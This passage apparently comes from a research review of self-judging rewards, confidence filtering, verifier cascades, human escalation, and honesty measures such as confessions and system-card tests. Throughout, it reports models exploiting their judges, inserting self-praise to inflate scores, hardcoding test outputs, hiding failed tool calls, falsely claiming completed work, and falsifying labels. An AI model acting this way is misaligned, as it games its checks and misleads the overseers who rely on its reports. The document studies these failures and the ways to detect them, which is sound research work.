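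The same imbalance makes the test unusually easy. The judge was far better at the task than the writer because only the writer had to work without reasoning. Instead of choosing among the candidates, a developer with such a judge could use the judge's own answers, which would be right more than four times as often. In practice, the writer normally reasons as well as it can before anyone checks its work, so the judge lacks this advantage and is more likely to make the same mistakes as the writer. This happened in Jin and colleagues' study, where medical models still accepted about 90% of their own wrong answers after answering the questions again without seeing their earlier answers.

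The coding problems show that this method may not help when the judge lacks the ability to solve the problem. Zhou had judges of several sizes write their own solution before assessing the 16 candidates. The judge with 8 billion parameters still passed more candidates than were correct, but the gap between its pass rate and the true rate fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For the judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points. Correct programs also rarely match word for word, so the judge still has to decide whether each candidate works, without the guarantee that exact matching provides.

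Zhou also used the solve-first verdict as the training reward. Over three short runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation did not occur and the model did not learn to deceive the judge. But the model's accuracy at solving problems stayed flat.

### A self-judging run that improved

He and colleagues, whose runs with agreement rewards collapsed, got a much better result when they trained on the model's own verdicts. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 106 as 4 × 25 + 6. They prompted the model to write an expression, then prompted it again to check whether the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and equalled the target.

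He and colleagues trained base versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Both reached higher accuracy on new puzzles than when trained with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the share of verdicts that matched the truth dropped, which they interpret as the model trying to exploit its judge. The share then recovered and settled above 50%. The true success rate rose throughout, and the model didn't collapse.

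The most plausible reason is that a Countdown answer is easy to check without solving the puzzle. Four numbers can be ordered, bracketed and joined by the basic operations in up to 7,680 ways, but checking one of them takes three steps of arithmetic. To check a bare answer to a GSM8K word problem, such as 18, the judge has to solve the problem. A judge without room to do this can only consider whether 18 looks reasonable.

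The prompts also tied the verdict to specific calculations. One told the judge not to look for an expression of its own, which is the opposite of commit-first judging. That makes sense for Countdown, where many different expressions can be correct and a judge that can't find one may still recognise one. Both remedies make the verdict depend on a calculation, either checking the candidate's arithmetic or solving the problem afresh.

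He and colleagues classify this reward as external because the rules of arithmetic determine the result. But the model did the arithmetic itself and could get it wrong, so the check wasn't external. The check's reliability depended on how well the model followed the instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The chat-trained version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

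This evidence is weaker than the contrast with Zhou's runs suggests. He et al. write that a true scoring function was used "for reward score computation" but don't make clear whether it contributed to the self-judging reward. They also used reinforcement learning with fresh answers at every step, whereas Zhou ran two rounds of DPO on 128 problems each. A fairer comparison would run one training method on both tasks. For Countdown, a short program can check every answer perfectly with almost no compute, so the result matters mainly for tasks that are easy to check but hard to check with a program.

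### Selecting verdicts by confidence

If wrong verdicts cause the damage, a developer may try to train only on verdicts the model is confident in. Suppose a model labels 1,000 answers for training, and the developer selects among them either by the model's confidence or by checking the labels against an answer key.

| Answers | Number | Kept by confidence | Kept by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 500 | 500 | 500 |
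| Right, low confidence | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Share right | 65% | 83% | 100% |

Selecting examples by confidence cuts the share of wrong ones from 35% to 17%, but it also removes the correct low-confidence answers, which are the most useful for training. The wrong examples that remain all have high confidence. Such mistakes often follow a pattern, so they are less likely to cancel out in training than the scattered errors that the filter removed. If training then makes the model more confident in general, more of its mistakes will pass the same threshold in the next round.

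In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) used this kind of selection to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who analysed sharpening.) They trained it on 15% of a preference dataset with its original labels, then had it score pairs of answers from the rest. At first they kept a pair only if the reward model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. When too few pairs qualified, they switched to pairs whose probabilities differed by at least 30 percentage points. They trained the reward model on the selected pairs and repeated the procedure until few pairs qualified.

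The final reward models performed 7.88% better on average than those trained on the 15% alone, and about as well as those trained on all the original labels. This is good evidence that confident labels can replace many human ones under favourable conditions. Here, people provided the first labels and the unlabelled answers were fixed in advance, so, unlike in Zhou's runs, no model was adapting its answers to exploit the reward model while it was learning. Such exploitation can begin only in the final step, when the reward model is used to train a language model.

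The procedure cannot remove a confident mistake. If the reward model rates the worse of two answers much higher, the pair passes the filter with its labels reversed. Selected pairs also stay in the data for later rounds, so an early mistake continues to influence training. The 55% threshold is fairly low and probably lets through many pairs whose answers the reward model rates almost equally.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, reduce the weight of uncertain verdicts without discarding them. In their method, COSE, one model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. The judge's score is the reward for an answer, and the update has weight

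$$w = v\, c_V\, c_J,$$

which the program keeps between 0.1 and 1. Here $v$ is the model's rating of the question, $c_V$ its confidence in that rating, and $c_J$ its confidence in the verdict on the answer. A wrong answer that the judge accepts with high confidence therefore still gets nearly full weight. Wei and colleagues state that confidence is no guarantee of correctness.

Their measure of confidence can also give nearly full weight to a verdict the judge is unsure of. For each token of the verdict, they use the formula given earlier for output consistency, $1 - H/\log M$, with $M$ set to the size of the model's vocabulary. They then average over the whole verdict. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the judge is evenly divided between "correct" and "incorrect", the entropy is $\log 2$ and the confidence for that token is 1 − 0.69/11.9, or about 0.94. The verdict therefore loses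 only about 6% of its weight, and averaging makes the loss even smaller if the judge writes other tokens about which it is certain. Dividing the entropy by $\log 2$ instead of $\log M$ would give that token a confidence of 0.

COSE also selects which questions to repeat in training, favouring those for which the judge accepts about half the answers. Questions for which it accepts every answer come up less often. This limits how often training reinforces a mistake that the judge always accepts, but it also means the model rarely gets another chance to correct that mistake.

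The reported gains are hard to interpret. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved its average accuracy on ten sets of general questions from 46.6% to 86.5%, including a rise from 30% to 83% on GPQA. That would put it level with the trained 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 86.8%. This result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. For the other three models, COSE scored 2 to 3 points higher than MAE, a similar self-judging method without confidence weights. That difference is a more believable estimate of what COSE as a whole adds, although the two methods differ in more than the weights.

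## Studies of filtering outputs and sending doubtful ones to people

A developer can also use a model's confidence without training on it, by releasing the outputs that score above a threshold and sending the rest to reviewers. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the released outputs and more work for the reviewers.

Costs determine where the threshold should be. Let $s$ be the probability that an answer is right, $c_{\text{mis}}$ the cost of releasing a wrong answer, and $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of a review. If reviewers correct every error they see, releasing an answer costs $(1-s)\,c_{\text{mis}}$ on average, so the developer should release it when

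$$s \ge 1 - \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{mis}}}.$$

If a review costs \$2 and a released error costs \$40, an output is worth reviewing when its probability of being correct is below 95%. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they see, review is worth half as much and the threshold drops to 90%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, bases its escalation policy on these two costs and estimates the cost of an error from the customers that error would drive away.

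The rule depends on calibration. If answers at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, releasing one costs \$8 on average, four times the cost of checking it. The score should also come from a fresh conversation, because models tend to rate their own work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it. Choosing a threshold requires labelled examples. In an exploratory simulation in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), increasing the number of examples from 96 to 384 reduced the median share of verdicts escalated from 32% to 13% and the error rate among accepted verdicts from 5.2% to 2.9%.

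Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewer hours and send reviewers the least confident answers until the hours run out. This only requires confidence scores that rank the answers well. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and how much the check costs. For example, reviewers might check an answer about a drug dose before a slightly more doubtful one about a shop's opening hours.

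### Errors that reviewers never see

Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers a week and sends the 20% with the lowest confidence to reviewers. If the questions then become unfamiliar, the model can be wrong more often and worse at flagging its errors, because its confidence on such questions tends to follow how consistent its answers are rather than how accurate they are.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
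|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong among the 2,000 reviewed | 600 (30%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Wrong among the 8,000 released | 400 (5%) | 1,800 (22.5%) |

The reviewers would notice that their queue contains twice as many errors, but they couldn't work out how many errors the service had released. If the model flags a share $r$ of its errors and reviewers find $k$ errors in the queue, the service has released $k(1-r)/r$ errors. The reviewers know $k$ but not $r$, because $r$ depends on answers they never see.

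The review queue may not change after the shift. If 24% of the answers are wrong and the model flags a quarter of those, reviewers find 600 errors among 2,000 answers, as they did before, but 22.5% of the released answers are wrong.

A random audit of the unflagged answers solves this problem. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, the auditors need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

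answers. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is 1,825. That would nearly double the reviewers' workload for the week, although about 1,490 are enough when there are only 8,000 to sample from. Detecting a large change takes far fewer. A sample of 100 would contain about 5 errors before the shift and 22 or 23 after it.

The auditors also have to recognise the errors. If they find only 70% of them and never mark a correct output as wrong, they will measure a true error rate of 5% as 3.5%.

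### A cascade whose figures looked good

In a cost-saving cascade, a cheap model answers every question and another model, the verifier, checks the answers. When the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger model answers the question instead. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many errors get past the verifier. They calculated its false-accept rate on maths problems with known answers, which the verifier did not see. The cheap models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers came from OpenAI.

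On school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest cheap model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for the three largest models were similar. Rajput and colleagues conclude that better models make subtler errors, and warn that the problem grows as cheap models improve. But the number of errors released also depends on how many the cheap model makes. If it gets 60% of questions wrong and the verifier accepts 12% of those answers, 7.2% of all its answers are undetected errors. If it gets 10% wrong and the verifier accepts 55% of those, 5.5% are.

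On harder problems, stronger verifiers cut the false-accept rate for the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 42% with GPT-4o-mini to between 5% and 9% with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. However, GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the questions, which Rajput and colleagues argue cancels the savings the cascade was meant to provide. Most of these escalations were necessary because the 7-billion-parameter model got 39% of the questions wrong, and even a perfect verifier would have escalated those. The reported rates imply that GPT-4.1 rejected only about 15% of the right answers.

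They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the replacement answers, hoping it would need less help in later rounds. Estimating the error rate from the verifier's verdicts would have given about 3% throughout. The true error rate among the delivered answers rose from 14% to 32%, while the rate for a copy without this training stayed near 13%.

The operator's figure looked good because the verifier was assessing its own earlier decisions. It had already approved every answer from the cheap model that reached users, so the figure would have stayed low however many of those answers were wrong. The verifier could raise it only by rejecting some of the replacements.

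These numbers come from a single training run, but the gap is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs. The training harmed every small model Rajput and colleagues tried. In the worst cases it broke the format of the model's answers, so some of the measured errors may be answers the scoring program couldn't parse.

### Loops that correct errors and loops that reinforce them

A corrective loop trains the cheap model only on questions where the verifier rejected its answer, with the stronger model's answers as targets, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts never enter the training data. A self-training loop also trains on the accepted answers, including the wrong ones, so it can reinforce errors that the verifier misses.

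Because no real training run improved the cheap model, Rajput and colleagues compared the two loops only in a simulation. In it, a simple classifier learned to sort inputs into ten classes, and the verifier accepted everything in a fixed "blind" region. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Training | Delivered answers that were wrong | Operator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 4.8% |
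| Corrections and accepted answers | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| Corrections only | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| True answers to all questions, perfect verifier | 0% | 0% |

Reinforcing the accepted answers gave worse results than training on corrections alone, but better results than no training. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a self-training loop makes a system worse than leaving it untrained, although Rajput and colleagues had predicted that it could.

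They also propose a conservation claim, which they label a conjecture. If the cheap model starts with error rate $q_0$ and the verifier with false-accept rate $\beta_0$, a corrective loop removes the errors the verifier detects and leaves the rest, so the delivered error rate settles near $q_0\beta_0$. In the simulation this product was 33.4%, but the corrective loop ended at 24.9% because learning from the detected errors also fixed some of the undetected ones.

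Rajput and colleagues therefore treat $q_0\beta_0$ as an approximate upper limit. They prove the limit only for a simplified model in which the blind region never moves and corrections never create new hidden errors. The second condition matters a great deal because the delivered error rate more than doubled in the real training run. They restrict the claim to loops that improve the cheap model and have not yet observed such a loop with language models.

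The simulation also tested random audits, which are a good way to measure hidden errors but an inefficient way to remove them. Auditing 40% of the items and adding the errors found to the training data lowered the delivered error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audited items lay outside the blind region.

### When the model decides whether to answer

Some systems let the model decide when to decline a question. The Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether confidence controls that decision. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled for calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

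GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or wording, or the availability of relevant information. When its confidence was about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

But abstaining removed more right answers than wrong ones. The number of wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, and the number of right ones from 637 to 300, so accuracy on the questions the model answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and this may have made the model too cautious.

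To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each question, they calculated a confidence margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
2. They selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy.
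3. They subtracted the average activations of the low-margin group from those of the high-margin group. The result is a direction in the model's internal state that goes with higher confidence.
4. While the model processed 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this direction to its activations, or subtracted it.

Without this steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over eleven of the network's layers, the rate was 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

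Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that the additional answers given under high-confidence steering were right about 51% of the time, so the answers the cautious model withheld were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is partly a result of the method. The model chooses the most probable option, and abstaining is one of the options, so lowering its probability reduces the abstention rate almost by definition. The probability of abstaining also helped define the steering direction. The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this state represents a belief about being right.

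Other results suggest that a model's readiness to answer is partly separate from its belief that the answer is correct. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also found that steering the newer Gemma 4 31B along the part of the stated-confidence signal unrelated to answer probability changed how often the model abstained.

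Models are also poor at following confidence thresholds set in a prompt. When GPT-4o was told to abstain if its confidence fell below a threshold, the fitted results imply that with a threshold of 46%, it would abstain half the time even when it was 80% confident. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. A developer who wants a particular threshold should have a program apply it to a measured confidence score.

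### How many errors human review removes

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study, tested escalation with hundreds of paid raters. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. A fact-checking model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the majority. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%.

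On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed, with the raters right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When raters could also see the web evidence that the model had found, it rose to 91.3%. The reported percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

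| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Errors among the 280 | Errors among the other 1,638 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 111 | 125 | 236 |
| Raters without help | 80 | 125 | 205 |
| Raters with web evidence | 43 | 125 | 168 |

The threshold worked fairly well, because the 15% of sentences it sent to people contained 47% of the model's errors. But people never saw the other 125 errors, which make up about three-quarters of those left in the best arrangement. Even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences.

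The gain also took a lot of time. Raters with web evidence completed about 15 ratings an hour, and each sentence received about six ratings. At that rate, rating the 280 sentences takes roughly 120 hours, or nearly two hours for each error removed.

A better confidence score can save much of this effort. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), Oni, Sengupta and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. Clinicians had already made these decisions for 136 patients, so the researchers could simulate a review without recruiting anyone. The model disagreed with the clinicians on only 56 of 780 decisions, but those errors affected about a third of the patients.

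The table shows the share of the group that clinicians would have had to review to leave at most 5% of all patients with an uncorrected error.

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence learned from clinicians' decisions first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (an ideal that requires knowing the answers) | 29.8% |

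Stated confidence did poorly because 96% of the scores were 8 or higher out of 10. The program multiplied the scores for each patient's decisions, so the order of the patients depended mostly on how many decisions each one had.

The learned score instead uses the clinicians' verdicts on similar decisions. If clinicians have reviewed $n$ such decisions and overturned $e$ of them, the estimated chance of error is

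$$\hat p = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4},$$

where $\pi$ is an initial estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of drug change. With an initial estimate of 20%, and 4 of 16 decisions overturned, the result is 24%. The estimate starts at $\pi$ and approaches the observed rate as reviews accumulate.

Oni and colleagues also use these estimates to predict how many errors remain among the unreviewed patients. The prediction was cautious, reaching 5% when the true figure was 2.1%. But it extrapolates from reviewed patients. If the model handled one kind of treatment change badly and its answers there always received high confidence, reviewers would seldom see an example, so a random audit would still be needed.

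Signals inside the model may help find some errors that aren't apparent from its output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing answers to financial questions for review. If reviewers could check 20% of the answers, a probe of the model's activations caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) did for Qwen3-8B, and 12 points more for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did no better than a combination of output signals, and it caught only 26% of that model's confident errors.

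Sending doubtful answers to another model costs less than sending them to a person, but the other model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 12 confident errors by one judge on a set of graded essays and had three language models judge the same cases. The models gave the same wrong verdict 33 times out of 36, compared with about 18 expected if errors were independent. Human raters had been unanimous on only half of these cases, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

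### What reviewers should be shown

Reviewers can remove only the errors they recognise, so researchers have long tried to help them with written critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who read a model's critiques found more flaws in its answers, both minor and serious, in about the same time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of it. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic in that study outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Inserted bugs may be easier to find than a model's natural mistakes.

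An explanation can increase trust without helping people judge an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence, which participants couldn't see, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

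Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording, such as "I am not sure", matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two agreed. People's estimates of whether the model was correct became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and when they replaced a model's answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they had rejected. Warning reviewers that an answer is doubtful is useful only if they have some way to find a better one.

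Too much trust can also make reviewers check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer that overrated the writer of a draft examined less of it and let more errors through. The reviewer was a language model whose prompt included the costs of checking, so the result may not apply to people.

Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence by varying what people saw while checking the low-confidence sentences. Web evidence alone raised average individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led people to rely on it too much.

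The best form of help also changed as the raters gained experience. By a later round, unassisted raters' average individual accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Web evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing raters the model's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy.

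## What developers do and report

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with at most 30 billion parameters, and many tested one reward at a time. Developers of larger models combine a model's judgments with human labels, known answers and program checks. Their reports can show that a method was used at scale alongside these other signals, but they rarely isolate the effect of the model's judgments. Developers also choose what to publish, so they may never report methods that failed.

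### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, describes two training stages that use a model's judgments. In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model judged which of two answers better fit a principle. The researchers used the probability it gave to each answer as a label to train a preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning.

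The judge's probabilities were the training labels, so its overconfidence affected training directly. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually put nearly all its probability on one answer. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, so a 99% preference counted as 60%. Each label still favored the same answer, but the most confident verdicts had much less influence.

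The model judged harm, while human comparisons still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Human raters found models trained this way less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, however, the models began adding stock reassurances to their answers. The paper is good evidence that a model can apply a written standard of conduct, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise its own factual errors.

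### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes a closer link between self-judgment and external checks in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. For tasks such as maths and coding, programs or known answers supply the reward. For open-ended requests, K2 writes several responses and then compares them in pairs using written criteria.

Moonshot first trains the critic on preference data, then keeps updating it during reinforcement learning using K2's responses to tasks with checkable results. Moonshot expects what the critic learns from these tasks to transfer when it judges tasks that have no external check. Yax and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because models trained to predict their accuracy on arithmetic relied instead on consistency in other subjects. K2's benchmark scores measure the finished model's performance,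 so they can't show how well the critic's judgment transferred.

The criteria also include rules against tricks that could sway the critic. A response may not open by praising the user or explain why it is good. Other rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledges that the criteria may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions. Training can therefore reward K2 for leaving out justified doubts, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to rely on its stated confidence.

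### A proof verifier and a check on the verifier

A mathematical proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty steps, so matching the final answer isn't enough to show that the proof is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, the verifier, to assess proofs and used it to train another to write them. The verifier lists a proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. During training, it receives a higher reward when its score is closer to an expert's.

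A verifier rewarded only for its score can earn full reward on a wrong proof by giving it 0 while describing a fault that doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore used further expert marks to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. Adding this check to the reward raised the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the verifier's scores. Because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that get high ratings without being better.

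The proof writer also has to assess its own work. Before this training, when DeepSeek asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found faults, as one would expect from self-attribution bias. For a response in the required format, the new reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1-|\hat s-s|),$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $\hat s$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-assessment. If $m$ is 1, the possible rewards for fully right and fully wrong proofs are:

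| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer claims it is right | Writer admits it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The writer therefore gets more reward for admitting that a proof failed than for claiming it succeeded, and the most for writing a good proof. Failing on purpose doesn't increase the reward, as it did under some of the calibration rewards that Tan and colleagues studied. But the formula treats the verifier's score as the truth, so if the writer and verifier miss the same fault, the writer gets the full reward for a false claim of success.

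Experts supplied the early labels, and DeepSeek later automated the labeling. Its system generates many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks any faults they report. A proof is labeled correct if the meta-verifier confirms none of those faults. This protects against invented faults, but if every analysis misses a real fault, the proof gets a wrong label, and the next verifier trains on that label.

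DeepSeek reports that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation per problem. These are strong results for a system that depends heavily on model judgments, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding honest self-assessment, because training also included a better verifier and a lot of new data.

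### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a simpler way to fool a judge. The team's models predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. Developers can use these predictions to train software agents without running the real environment.

In reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team uses a language model judge to score each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The average, multiplied by five, gives a reward between 5 and 25. Some examples also come with a program that checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's scores and the program's results in a ratio of 9 to 1.

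During training, the model learned to insert praise for its own work into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the predictions more accurate.

The Qwen Team credits the program checks with giving the reward a stable anchor, but at this ratio the checks can't remove the incentive for self-praise by themselves. If the ratio sets the weights within each reward, passing the program check adds 2.5 points, and raising the judge's average score by one point adds 4.5. Self-praise that raised the average by a little over half a point would therefore add more to the reward than passing the check.

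Two other changes deal with self-praise more directly. The judge's instructions require an exact match wherever the output is fully determined, such as the contents of a file, so praise inserted there doesn't raise the score. A program also extracts the predicted output before judging, so the judge doesn't see the model's reasoning or any praise in it.

The wording of the judge's question also mattered. Training barely improved the model with one alternative, which asked whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. If the judge is instead asked to pick the real output over the prediction, it can only guess when the two are identical, so a perfect prediction receives a random reward.

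Across the whole training process, the larger model's average score on the team's benchmark rose from 54.74 to 58.71 out of 100, and the smaller one's from 47.73 to 56.39. These gains include the effects of two earlier training stages, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A separate run comes closer to isolating it. The team applied reinforcement learning, using only terminal data, to a model with no training in simulating environments. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminal tasks and from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering tasks, which were not in the training data.

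Language models also scored these benchmarks, using the same five criteria. They could see the environment's real output, which makes their verdicts much more reliable than an opinion about an unaided answer. Training an agent in environments simulated by the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model raised its score on a separate benchmark, QwenClawBench, from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the score ended at 47.8. This suggests that the predictions had become more useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the program checks.

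### Confessions

A developer can also reward a model for reporting what it did wrong. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it for a confession, in which it listed the instructions it should have followed, whether it had complied with each, and any uncertainties.

A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a model makes a program pass its tests by writing the expected outputs into the code. If the tests don't detect this, the model keeps its reward for the answer even when its confession reveals the trick. It then gains nothing by hiding the trick, as long as the judge can usually tell an honest confession from a false one. If false denials convinced the judge, training could reinforce them, much as Zhou's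 runs reinforced convincing wrong answers.

When the model misbehaved on twelve sets of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it confessed about 74% of the time on average. OpenAI also reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, but that is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If both averages applied to the same 1,000 responses, the model would have misbehaved in about 171, confessed in 127 of those and failed to confess in the other 44, or 26% of the 171.

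Training made the model's confessions only modestly more honest, so the model could already report much of its misconduct when asked. A program can use a confession as a reason to reject an answer or send it to a person, but confessions don't prevent the misconduct.

Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. It can sincerely report that it followed the instruction to be accurate, and a judge that misses the same error would reward that report. Confessions therefore work better for actions the model has a record of, such as skipping a test or ignoring a length limit, than for factual mistakes. Asking for the confession as a follow-up also makes self-attribution bias more likely, though rewarding honest admissions may counteract it.

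### Honesty about failed work in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also measure whether finished models report their failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's tests and risks, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model needs a search tool that isn't working, and OpenAI counts how often its final message doesn't mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol made misleading claims about its work four times as often as Astra, including false reports that it had completed an action or checked a result.

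These tests measure a model's honesty about events in the conversation, such as whether a search ran. They don't measure calibration, because a model could report every failed search and still be overconfident in its answers.

OpenAI tested factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. Users provide an external check, but they can report only errors they notice. The test may also favour a new model, since it uses only questions that older models got wrong.

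The card's broadest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Each model continued the same conversations, and an automated monitor checked for bad behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Low-severity cases include overstating confidence or success. The table also includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
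|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Coding tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Coding tasks where the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Apollo runs in which the model falsified data labels | 36% of 100 | 0.17% of 10,000 |

The first row covers several kinds of behaviour, including attempts to exploit a reward, so it isn't a rate of overconfidence. OpenAI states that flags for concealed uncertainty were among those that fell.

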